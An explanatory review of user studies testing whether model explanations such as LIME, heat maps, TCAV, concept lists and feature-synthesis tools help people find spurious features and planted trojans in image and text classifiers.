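In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

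The 27 participants were graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers and no explanations. The classifier got eight right, but mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations, which showed the patches that contributed most to each answer, and answered the questions again. Three evaluators read the responses and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

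| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The rise from 12 to 25 is too large to be chance, whichever students changed their answers. The fall in trust is less certain, and might not be significant at the 5% level if a few students gained trust.

It is harder to say how much of the change was due to LIME. No separate control group looked at the ten photographs twice without explanations, and some students might have spotted the snow on a second look. Students could also detect the defect without LIME, because the two errors were exactly the ones that a snow rule would produce. Twelve students named snow from the predictions alone, and most of the group distrusted the classifier from the start.

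The questions also helped, because asking how an algorithm tells two animals apart invites people to look for a rule, and the students were asked again while looking at pictures that singled out the snow. Finally, no students judged a sound classifier, so they might have lost some trust in any model whose explanations looked patchy. The experiment is good evidence that people with some training can read an explanation that points to something as recognisable as snow, but weak evidence that they would find a fault in a model whose answers all looked right.

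### The same animals with control groups

Colin, Fel and colleagues dealt with the first of these problems in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They tested 242 online workers on a similar biased classifier, in eight groups of about 30. Six groups each saw a different type of heat map, one saw the fake maps described earlier, and one saw no explanation. Participants then predicted the classifier's answers on new photographs with no heat map in view. Half of the classifier's answers were wrong, so that participants could not do well just by naming the animal.

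Grad-CAM helped most, but participants who saw SmoothGrad (78.0%) or Occlusion (78.1%) also scored higher than the group without explanations (62.9%). Occlusion covers parts of the image and records how the output changes. Scores with the other three methods were between 68% and 73%, too close to the control group's to rule out chance. Since all participants saw many of the classifier's mistakes, the better heat maps must have added something that the predictions did not make obvious. But participants only had to learn the classifier's rule, and the study did not ask them whether the rule was a defect or whether they would use the model.

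Colin and colleagues ran two more experiments of the same size. In one, people learned how a classifier separated two plant families whose leaves have similar shapes. Three methods helped, though less than with the wolves. The best, SmoothGrad, raised final accuracy from 78.6% to 86.3%. In the other, people had to predict when a standard image classifier would confuse kit foxes with red foxes. None of the six methods helped. The control group finished at 58.8%, and the heat-map groups finished between 54% and 63%.

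They suggest that the difference arises because a heat map shows which parts of an image affect the model's output, but not which properties of those parts matter. Snow is separate from the dog, so highlighting it nearly identifies the feature the model uses. If the map highlights the ears of both foxes, people still don't know whether the model is using their shape, size or colour. In support of this, heat maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. But there were only three tasks, and other differences between them could explain the pattern. The standard measures of how faithfully a heat map reflects the model did not predict which maps would help.

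The block-animal study by Sixt and colleagues had a similar problem, even though its questions named every candidate feature. The concept explanations highlighted regions of the image, but the animal's colour and the shape of its blocks occupy the same region. One participant complained that the highlighted area could mean colour, shape or rotation. Naming a feature is therefore not enough to let people confirm it if the explanation can't distinguish it from other features in the same region.

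### Marking suspicious features on a list

In other studies, people see the features a model uses and strike out the ones that don't belong. Ribeiro and colleagues ran an early study of this kind on a text classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. It was 94.0% accurate on held-out posts but only 57.3% accurate on web pages about the same subjects, because it relied on features such as authors' names and message headers. Online workers with no expertise in machine learning saw the ten most important words in each of ten posts and marked words for deletion. After three rounds of deletion and retraining, each taking under four minutes, the classifiers did much better on the web pages, which the workers had never seen.

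In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) asked people to judge the features that a neural network learns, rather than individual words. They showed each of a network's 30 features as a word cloud of the phrases that activated it most strongly. For a network that sorted biographies into surgeons and nurses, ten workers looked at each cloud and said whether it suggested a surgeon, a nurse or either. If the majority disagreed with how the network used a feature, the researchers switched that feature off and retrained the final layer.

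This disabled about 11 of the 30 features on average and made the network's errors fall more evenly on men and women. A measure of the imbalance dropped from 0.250 to 0.163 for false positives and from 0.338 to 0.149 for false negatives. The instructions had told the workers that gender-related words should not count as evidence for either job, so they knew which defect to look for.

Even so, they kept many features that mixed gender with occupation, such as one that responded to "she supervises nursing students". When the task was detecting abusive language, switching off the features that the workers rejected increased the gender bias. Many of the remaining features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women. A single annotator mostly reversed the increase by switching off every feature involving gender words, but this somewhat reduced accuracy. The workers could recognise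 irrelevant features, but were less successful with features that combined relevant and irrelevant signals.

Concept bottleneck models make the list easier to read. They score an image for named concepts, such as "beak" or "beach", and compute the label from those scores. The list is therefore part of the model rather than a post hoc explanation of it. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) asked 30 machine-learning practitioners and researchers to edit such models in nine scenarios. In one, every training picture of a keyboard also contained a cat, and the test pictures had none. Participants saw the ten concepts that counted most towards "keyboard" and removed the ones that made no sense, without being told which concept was spurious.

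They removed between three and four concepts per scenario, in about 34 seconds. Accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%, whereas removing the same number at random lowered it to 60.4%. An automatic procedure that could check its choices against the test data reached 74.0%. The random comparison makes this some of the best evidence that people can make useful judgements from a list. However, this is an easy form of the problem, since "cat" stands out among reasons for calling something a keyboard.

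*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) goes on to examine how best to repair the model after people have marked the concepts. Only six people took part, all computer science graduate students. In the instructions, the researchers used the wolf-and-snow story as an example and, for one of the two models, said they had added possible spurious concepts to the list. One task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds when the background usually matched the type of bird, and the other was to tell cats from dogs when one was more often indoors.

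The paper compares simple removal with its own method, CBDebug, which uses the marked concepts to find training images that break the spurious pattern, such as a waterbird on land, and gives them more weight in retraining. CBDebug also blends pictures of the marked concepts into images that fit the pattern. The table shows accuracy on the combination of class and background where the model does worst.

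| Model and task | Original | Concepts removed | Removed, then ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net (concepts as image patches), birds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| PIP-Net, cats and dogs | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Post-hoc model (concepts as words), birds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Post-hoc model, cats and dogs | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |

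Correctly marking a bad feature is not enough to improve the model. When the concepts were words, removing the marked ones sharply lowered the worst group's accuracy, apparently because the model had learned too little else. With ordinary retraining, the model found new shortcuts. After people removed "beach" and "lake", it began relying on "water". CBDebug's gains of 4.8 to 26.1 percentage points therefore reflect the retraining method as well as the students' judgement, and the largest gain varied widely between sessions.

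Judging which concepts are spurious may not require a person. GPT-3.5-turbo, an old language model by 2025, marked the spurious word concepts using a short definition of the term. With its choices, CBDebug reached 58.3% on birds and 87.5% on cats and dogs, about the same as with the students' choices.

The method also works inside a small language model. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) tested it on a classifier trained only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted the job perfectly. The researchers extracted 67 features that the classifier used, read examples of the text that activated each one, and switched off the 55 they judged irrelevant to the job. Accuracy on the worst combination of gender and job rose from 24.4% to 76.0%, and to 89.0% after retraining. The researchers judged the features themselves and knew they had planted gender as the shortcut,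 so the result shows that the features were readable enough to confirm it, but not whether an outsider would have found it.

### A procedure for checking a suspicion

In their 2022 paper, Adebayo and colleagues give practical advice for confirming that a model relies on a visible signal. Combined with their comparison between models and their spurious score, it makes a four-step procedure. For the knee model, the engineer would:

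1. Select X-rays that contain the hospital tag. A heat map of an untagged X-ray has no tag to highlight. For training-point ranking, the X-ray under examination should likewise have a tag.
2. Compute the explanation for "severe", the class that the tag is thought to favour.
3. Do the same for a sound model, for example one trained on X-rays with the tags painted over.
4. Add the tag to X-rays without it, remove it from X-rays that have it, and measure how the output changes.

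The third step matters because a heat map may highlight a conspicuous tag whether or not the model uses it. Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient heat maps of tagged images with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. On their scale, 1 means identical:

| Images | Similarity for the defective model | Similarity for the sound model |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
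| Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 |

On the dog photographs, the maps suggested the defect slightly more strongly for the sound model than for the defective one, so an engineer who checked only one model could easily reject a good one. TCAV was less prone to such false alarms, but it did not reliably reveal reliance on the blurred background, even when the researchers tested for blur directly.

In the fourth step, removing a feature requires putting something in its place, and the replacement may resemble the original. *LIMEtree* (2020) points out that when LIME "hides" snow by filling each patch with its average colour, the resulting off-white mosaic still looks like snow. The output may then hardly change even if the model relies on snow. An engineer who paints over a tag should try several fillings, and also paste in a blank label of the same size to check whether the model reacts to any foreign object.

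It also helps to record which way each change moves the model's output. Sixt and colleagues altered one attribute of their block animals at a time. Changing the colour flipped 7.1% of the model's answers, and changing the background, which was unrelated to the class, flipped 2.6%. The two attributes differed more clearly in direction. Colour changes consistently moved the output towards one animal and explained 75% of the variation in how far it moved, while background changes moved it either way at random and explained under 1%.

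### What the explanation adds to a direct test

Once the engineer can add and remove the tag, the explanation adds little to deciding whether the model relies on it. A high spurious score shows that it does, whatever the heat map looks like. This direct test also measures the size of the effect and doesn't depend on anyone's skill in reading visual explanations. That skill is limited. In the 200-person study, even participants who knew which signals to suspect rejected the defective model only if they had TCAV scores.

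Looking at a model's outputs without altering the inputs cannot replace the direct test. In a pilot for the block-animal study, *Two4Two* (2021), 30 people looked at images sorted by the model's output. Of these people, 83% recognised that the model used the position of the limbs, but only 43% identified one of the two planted biases and 47% the other.

An explanation can still help with the repair. A direct test shows that the knee model uses the tag, but not which part of the model to change, whereas the word clouds and concept lists let people switch off particular features. Explanations are also useful when nobody can edit the suspected feature, such as the signs of the hospital throughout the chest X-rays in Zech and colleagues' study. An engineer could use X-rays from each hospital as TCAV's examples, but each set would need the same mix of diagnoses, or the "hospital" concept might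 partly represent pneumonia.

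## Looking for a spurious feature that nobody has named

An engineer who hasn't thought of the hospital tag can't test for it by pasting it onto X-rays. Explanations are appealing mainly because they might bring the tag to the engineer's attention. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) examined whether explanations help in this way. They compared the explanations of sound and defective models, then asked 200 people to judge such models.

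### Where the guess comes in

Each kind of explanation in the paper leaves a choice to the person using it, and the wrong choice can hide the defect.

With TCAV, the person chooses the concepts. For the hand X-rays, the researchers picked the places that a radiologist inspects to judge bone age, such as the wrist and finger joints, so a chart of those concepts has no bar for the hospital tag. The rankings of these clinical concepts did not differ significantly between sound and defective models, whichever signal was planted. The researchers also tried software that cuts images into segments and uses these as concepts, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples.

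With training-point ranking, the engineer chooses the test image, so they have to pick an X-ray with a tag and then notice that the top-ranked training images have tags too. The ranking can even be falsely reassuring. People often check whether the top-ranked training images belong to the same class as the test image, and Adebayo and colleagues found that defective models did better on this check, presumably because the tag links images of one class.

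To find a spurious signal with heat maps, the engineer needs either an image that contains the signal or to notice something odd about the map of an ordinary image. The argument that discovery requires a prior guess is weakest for heat maps, because if every "severe" knee image in the test set has a tag, the engineer will come across highlighted tags without looking for them. They still have to recognise that the highlighting is a problem. A prior guess matters more when the signal is rare in the test images or hard to see.

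### Three measures of a heat map

The paper uses three measures to represent these situations. Each compares two heat maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which scores how alike two pictures look, with 1 for identical pictures.

- *Known-signal detection* compares the defective model's map of an image containing the signal with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. A high score is good.
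- *Cause for concern* compares the defective model's map of an ordinary image with a sound model's map of the same image. It represents a reviewer who sees only images without the signal. A high score is bad, because the map would give that reviewer no warning.
- *False alarm* compares the two models' maps of an image that does contain the signal. A high score is bad, because the sound model would look as defective as the other one.

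The table gives the results for hand X-rays. Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network.

| Signal and method | Known-signal detection | Cause for concern | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Tag, SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Tag, Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
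| Tag, Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Blur, Gradient | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Blur, SmoothGrad | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Blur, Integrated Gradients | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Blur, Guided Backpropagation | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

For gradient maps, known-signal detection falls from 0.65 for the tag to 0.21 for the blur, so even an engineer who correctly suspected the background would get little confirmation from the map. However, another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.70 for the blur model's gradient maps. The paper doesn't define that table's label, but the table seems to report the same comparison. The paper's conclusions agree with the lower figure.

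Guided Backpropagation scores best at detecting the tag, but its maps also differ least between defective and sound models. Earlier research cited in the paper found that methods of this type are insensitive to the parameters in a network's later layers. Guided Backpropagation may therefore score well partly because it highlights anything conspicuous, whatever the model has learned.

### What the cause-for-concern scores show

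Adebayo and colleagues' scores don't support their conclusion that heat maps fail to reveal reliance on the tag or the stripes when the reviewer doesn't know about the signal. With the tag, the cause-for-concern scores for Gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were between 0.32 and 0.42 across the three sets of images. The paper's guide classes 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. Weak similarity means the two models' maps looked quite different, which should count in the methods' favour. Only Guided Backpropagation, at 0.64 to 0.75, comes close to supporting the conclusion. For the other three methods, the scores for the blur were even lower, at 0.22 to 0.38, although the paper treats the blur as the hardest signal to detect.

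The scores also don't show that the maps would alert a reviewer, because there is no baseline from comparing sound models with each other. Two sound models trained from different random starts may also produce different maps. If they typically score 0.37 against each other, a score of 0.37 for a defective model doesn't distinguish it from a sound one. The researchers had five models per condition, so they could have made this comparison.

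Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, did use such a baseline, though with other models. They took 12 normal image classifiers that differed only in their random initialization. They scored a suspect model by how far its maps were from the 12 models' maps, relative to how far those maps were from each other. Their distance measure agrees well with human judgements of similarity. A suspect model counted as detected if its average score over 50 ordinary images was higher than that of every normal model.

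Four of the suspect models had been trained on sets of photographs in which some or all of the images, from 10% to 100% depending on the model, had the number of the correct class printed in the corner. Integrated Gradients detected all four models, Guided Backpropagation two and Grad-CAM one. None of the five methods in the study detected a model trained on photographs with blurred faces. Maps of ordinary images can therefore contain a trace of a spurious feature, depending on the method and the defect.

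This is still far from the engineer's situation. Denain and Steinhardt designed their tests to be easy, so that failing them would be more informative than passing. In a second test, they checked whether the maps looked most unusual on the images where the suspect model behaved abnormally. They point out that they supplied those images themselves, whereas a real auditor would have to anticipate them. The engineer also doesn't have 12 sound models for comparison.

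### A program in place of the reviewer

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected more broadly to the three measures. Heat maps, concept scores and training examples each need a different measure of similarity, so the results can't show which kind of explanation is best. The numbers are also hard to interpret. To show this, they made up ideal heat maps that highlighted a planted stripe for a defective model and the object itself for a sound one. These scored 0.991 on cause for concern, almost the same as maps of pure noise, which scored 0.996.

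The demonstration is a good argument for using baselines, but it doesn't show that the original scores are meaningless. Adebayo and colleagues found a similarity of less than 0.001 between two images of random noise. The two groups' SSIM scores evidently behave very differently, perhaps because of how each group scaled its images.

As an alternative, Cardozo and colleagues replaced the reviewer with a program:

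1. Choose a signal (a small square, a stripe, or noise over the whole image) and train 100 models that rely on it and 100 that do not.
2. Generate explanations from 70 models of each kind and label each explanation "spurious" or "not spurious".
3. Train a classifier to predict the label from the explanation alone.
4. Test it on explanations of new images from the remaining 60 models.

The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The idea is to measure how much the two sets of explanations differ, using their Jensen–Shannon divergence, D, which is 0 if the sets are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. A perfect classifier's average loss, in bits, would be 1 − D, so D could be calculated from the loss. Real classifiers are usually too far from perfect for this to give a good estimate, so the paper uses accuracy instead.

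The experiments used two datasets of simple computer-generated shapes, and Integrated Gradients produced the heat maps. The last column covers only images that lacked the signal and whose classes never had it in training.

| Shapes and signal | Heat maps | Influential training images | Extracted concepts | Heat maps, unaffected images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
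| Flat, stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Flat, noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 3D, square | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 3D, stripe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 3D, noise | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.98 |

The last column has the most surprising results. The ideal heat maps of such images contained no information the classifier could use, and it scored 0.49. With real heat maps of the 3D shapes, it was almost always right. Planting the signal in one class had apparently changed how the models processed images of the other classes.

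This doesn't show that a person would notice the difference. The classifier learned from labelled explanations of 70 models with the same signal it was tested on, whereas the engineer has one model and no labels. The signal was therefore "unknown" only in that it didn't appear in some of the images. A classifier can also detect statistical patterns across a whole map that are too faint for a person to see. And its output doesn't identify the feature, so an engineer who trusted it would still not know to check the tag.

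Cardozo and colleagues tested no human participants, and they say the information is often imperceptible to people. People might therefore fail to find the defect, just as people in the census experiment missed much of what a program could learn from the same SHAP scores.

### What 200 reviewers decided

Participants in the 2022 study judged dog-breed classifiers. They saw SmoothGrad heat maps, TCAV scores, training-point rankings or only the model's predictions, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The table shows the median ratings from the group the researchers had told about the possible signals and from the group they hadn't told. An asterisk marks a result that Adebayo and colleagues report as statistically significant.

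| What people saw | Not told: sound model | Not told: defective model | Told: sound model | Told: defective model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 3* | 4* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3* | 3 | 2* |
| Training-point ranking | 3* | 3* | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The paper's main conclusion, that none of the methods was effective for people who had not been told about the signals, is a little too strong. These people gave the defective model a median rating of 4 when they saw only predictions and 3 with any of the explanations. The drop is statistically significant, but 3 is the middle of the scale, so they had become doubtful without rejecting the model. Their doubt could be useful if it leads to further checks, but it wouldn't be enough if the rating decides whether a hospital uses the model.

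SmoothGrad and TCAV may also have helped uninformed people tell the models apart, since the median rating was 4 for the sound model and 3 for the defective one. Training-point ranking seems only to have made people more suspicious. But the paper's tests compared types of explanation for one model at a time, so they did not check whether an explanation lowered the defective model's rating by more than the sound model's. Medians on a five-point scale are also crude. The SmoothGrad and TCAV ratings of the sound model differed significantly from the control's even though all three medians were 4.

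Among informed people, only those with TCAV rejected the defective model, giving it a median rating of 2, against 4 in the control group, which saw only predictions. But informed TCAV users also rated the sound model lower than uninformed ones did, so the gap between the models was one point in both groups, as it was with SmoothGrad. Judging by the medians, telling TCAV users about the signals made them stricter but not clearly better at distinguishing the models. The informed control group preferred the defective model, 4 to 3, for no obvious reason, which suggests that one-point differences may be partly noise.

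The study is therefore good evidence that reviewers with these tools would often approve a defective model if nobody had warned them, but weaker evidence that a warning solves the problem.

The "sound" models may also have had faults. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that they ruled out only reliance on the three planted signals, so a participant who marked a "sound" model down might have noticed that it was using something else in the dog photographs, such as grass.

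Later work has not settled whether explanations help people find a spurious feature that nobody has named. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (2023), a small study of people familiar with machine learning, found no evidence that heat maps helped them choose between models, and it left open the question of spurious correlations.

### Knowing the kind of feature but not the feature

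People checking a model often have a rough idea of what might be wrong. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) tested this intermediate case with nine graduate students and a classifier that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. The researchers added words to the training data that predicted the label, such as six neutral adjectives inserted into positive reviews. They told the students that certain words were correlated with the labels, but not which ones.

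For each task, a student saw explanations for ten reviews that the classifier had misclassified, and could type in new text to see how it responded. One explanation method showed influential training reviews, another highlighted important words in the review itself, and a third highlighted important words in the influential training reviews.

| Explanation | Planted words identified | Average number of inputs tried |
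|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 |
| Highlighted words | 31.6% | 22.1 |
| Influential training reviews with highlighted words | 47.0% | 28.6 |

When they saw only the training reviews, the students mostly gave up early because they had to work out for themselves what several long texts had in common. Highlighting gave them specific words that they could test immediately. But even with the best method, they found fewer than half of the planted words, although they knew what kind of feature to look for. The study had only nine students and no group without explanations, so it is unclear how much they could have found just by experimenting with the classifier.

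The same paper describes a search in which the researchers had no particular word in mind. They took a classifier that detects hate speech in tweets, added up each word's attribution scores across the tweets it misclassified, and removed the words that were on a list of hate-speech terms. The top of the remaining list included "you", "the" and several punctuation marks. They then checked these by masking them in tweets. Masking "you" changed 13.6% of the predictions and masking "the" changed 12.7%, compared with 1.8% for a random word. They had found nothing by reading the most influential training tweets.

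This is a counterexample to the claim that discovery always needs a prior hypothesis. The researchers had to know that "the" shouldn't matter, but they didn't have to suspect it beforehand. Text makes this easier, because a highlighted word identifies the feature, while a highlighted patch of an image often doesn't.

Researchers disagree about whether newer tools can do the same for features that are not single words. *Position* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many separate features, are well suited to finding unknown concepts, even if other methods are better when the concept is already known. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes sparse autoencoders as promising for simple spurious features when data are scarce or corrupted, but says they often fail on data unlike the training data.

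## Tools that suggest possible defects for a person to check

If an engineer hasn't thought of the hospital tag, a program might suggest it. Several kinds of tools search a model or its training data and return candidates, such as a group of similar heat maps or a set of images the model gets wrong. A person then has to work out what each candidate shows and whether it is a fault. Researchers have tested only some of these tools with people other than the tools' inventors.

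### Clustering heat maps across a dataset

Someone looking through heat maps one at a time can easily miss a pattern that appears in only some of them. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, describe a method for sorting the maps into groups, which they call spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy):

1. Compute a heat map for every image in a class. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the model's output score back through its layers and divides it among the pixels.
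2. Measure how similar the maps are to each other.
3. Group the maps by spectral clustering, which uses the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the similarities. Large gaps between successive eigenvalues suggest that the maps fall into clearly separate groups.
4. Have a person look at examples from each group.

The researchers tried this on photographs of horses, using an older type of classifier that isn't a neural network. The method produced four groups. The maps highlighted the horse and rider in one group, hurdles and other parts of the riding scene in another, and a source tag at the edge of the photograph in the other two. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this tag. When the researchers pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

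The group already knew about the tag from individual heat maps, so finding it by clustering only checked the method. Clustering also revealed a fault that they had missed when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand, which is better evidence for the method. One of their neural networks accepted only square images, so they had padded the edges of the photographs. The network recognised some aeroplanes by this padding, which was usually plain blue because the planes were in the sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

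Lapuschkin and colleagues interpreted the groups themselves and did not test whether other people could. An engineer with many classes would have many groups to examine. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) reduces this work by scoring how cleanly each class's maps separate into groups, so a person can start with the most suspicious classes.

The method works best when some images in a class contain the signal and others don't. Delzer and Bender found that it worked less well when the feature was complex or when very few images broke the spurious pattern. If every "severe" knee has a tag, the maps may form a single group, though the engineer could still notice the tag highlighted in them.

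Some tools flag individual images. In *Detecting Spurious Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts*, Dammu and Shah (2023) train a small extra model for each class to predict when the main classifier will be wrong. They treat the features this extra model relies on as legitimate and draw a heat map of them for each image. They then flag any correctly classified image where the classifier's own heat map differs enough from this one. One flagged image showed that the classifier used the court to recognise tennis racquets.

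The tool flagged roughly 35% to 40% of the test images, many of them repeats of a few patterns. Dammu and Shah say that human judgement is vital for confirming the candidates, but they left measuring how many candidates people would confirm to future work. They also warn that the extra model may accept a spurious feature as legitimate if the data contain no counterexamples, which could easily happen with the knee X-rays.

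### Finding groups of inputs on which the model fails

Slice discovery software searches for groups of similar images, called slices, on which the model has a high error rate. It turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images have similar lists. It then clusters the images using both their embeddings and whether the model was right about them. A person who sees a slice of stop signs in snow, for example, might conclude that the model has trouble with snow.

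Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people reach correct conclusions from the groups of images, or slices, that such tools suggest. They trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs and planted no defects, so that they could study its natural errors. The 15 participants were computer science students who had taken a graduate course or worked in machine learning or a related field. Each saw 12 slices of 20 photographs. Four slices came from the tool Domino, four from the tool PlaneSpot, and four were random selections of the model's errors. The students did not know which were which. For each slice, they described a group of images on which they thought the model did badly.

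To check a description, the researchers found new photographs that matched it. They counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on these was at least 20 percentage points lower than on photographs of the same object in general.

| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions | Photographs that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
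| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino's advantage over random errors is statistically significant, but PlaneSpot's is not. The comparison with random errors is a strength of the study because it shows that people can form some correct hypotheses just by looking at mistakes. The results are less certain because the 180 descriptions came from only 15 people, and the researchers could find enough matching photographs to check only 136 of them.

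Slice discovery also needs the model to make errors on the test set. In the knee example, it could help if the test set included severe cases without a tag, since the model would probably get many of them wrong. If all the severe test cases have tags, there may be no such errors to group. Heat-map clustering doesn't have this limitation because it can separate images that the model classifies correctly for different reasons.

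### Synthesising images that trigger a class

Feature synthesis creates images instead of searching through existing ones. To look for what makes a model answer "severe", the software might paste a random patch into various X-rays, measure how strongly the model predicts "severe", adjust the patch to strengthen that prediction, and repeat many times. If the model relies on a tag, the patch may come to look like one, even if none of the engineer's X-rays contains a tag. Some versions adjust an image-generating network instead of individual pixels, which tends to make the results look more like real objects.

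For *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in a classifier with 1,000 classes. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes a model give a particular wrong answer when a trigger is present. They used three types of trigger:

- *Patches* pasted into the image. A smiley emoji, for instance, made the classifier answer "bullfrog".
- *Styles* applied to the whole image, such as the texture of elephant skin.
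- *Natural features*, meaning objects that were already in the photograph. The researchers relabelled some photographs containing forks as "cicada".

They then recruited 1,000 people and divided them into ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw images from a different synthesis method, and the tenth saw images from all nine. For each trojan, participants picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best single method, participants were right 49% of the time. Those who saw images from all nine methods did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. No method helped people identify style triggers reliably.

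These figures are hard to translate into a success rate for a real search. The software was given the class that each trojan produced, whereas an engineer would have to run it on every class, which is easy for five grades of arthritis but laborious for 1,000 classes. Participants also chose from a list containing the right answer and seven alternatives. Casper and colleagues warn that multiple-choice questions can make a failed method look successful, because one option may happen to resemble an image that is mostly noise. Participants did not judge images from a sound model, so the study did not measure a false-alarm rate.

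The group also tested 16 feature attribution methods on images that already contained the patch triggers, without human participants. Only Occlusion consistently highlighted the patch better than an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using the classifier.

A later competition dropped the multiple-choice format for part of the task. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) challenged researchers to name four secret natural-feature triggers in the same classifier by any method. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Five entries made 20 guesses, of which 15 were right, and two entries named all four triggers. The potted plant was the trigger for the trojan that produced "punching bag", but another entry guessed "boxing gloves", which is a sensible thing to associate with punching bags.

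Both entries that named every trigger compared the trojaned classifier with a sound one. One of them, TextCAVs, is a version of TCAV that needs only the name of a concept, not example images. A language model supplied a long list of words, and the method ranked them by how much more sensitive the trojaned classifier was to each word than the sound one. This result is encouraging for open-ended search, but the competitors were specialists who knew a trigger existed, and an engineer may not have a sound model to compare with. The competition also produced a new record on the original multiple-choice test, although style triggers remained difficult.

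### Having a language model propose patterns

For text classifiers, a language model can write the list of suspects. *UNMASK* automates the whole process, from proposing patterns to testing them:

1. GPT-4o reads small batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. For each one, it writes a line of code that checks whether a text contains the pattern.
2. The software removes duplicates and faulty code. It keeps patterns that go with a particular label in one part of the data and again in a part held back for checking.
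3. After the screening test on real examples described earlier, GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern without changing their meaning. A different language model checks that the correct label is still the same.
4. The software measures how much the edit lowers the classifier's probability for the label that goes with the pattern.

One test used classifiers that decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and the software selected ten for the final tests. Editing confirmed that a classifier based on the language model BERT used nine of them and one based on RoBERTa, a later model, used six. The nine included patterns researchers already knew, such as treating words like "not" and "never" in the second sentence as a sign of contradiction.

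The paper argues that a strong correlation in the data doesn't prove that a classifier relies on it. The best evidence is three patterns whose removal lowered BERT's probabilities by about 7 to 10 percentage points but RoBERTa's by less than 3. The paper also cites the pattern with the strongest correlation, because the test didn't show that either classifier used it. This evidence is weaker because the test had only 27 edited examples, and removing the pattern still lowered the probability by an estimated 7.4 points, nearly as much as removing negation words did.

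No user study tested whether these lists help developers. In the only human check, one reviewer read 100 of the edited texts and found that 94 kept their correct label. The method can find only patterns that fit in a line of code, so it would miss many differences in topic or style.

### Searching language-model training data

Researchers can also use the features that sparse autoencoders extract to search training data for suspicious correlations. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) pass each document through a language model and record which features become active. Another language model has already given each feature a short label, such as "mentions of dogs". The software then looks for pairs of features that occur together unusually often. It discards pairs with similar labels, such as "dog" and "pet", because their correlation is obvious,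 and a person reads the remaining pairs.

To test the method, Jiang and colleagues added ten texts with planted correlations, such as Croatian writing full of emojis, to 990 ordinary documents. The method recovered these correlations. A language model given the documents themselves found them in some runs but not others, depending on the order of the documents.

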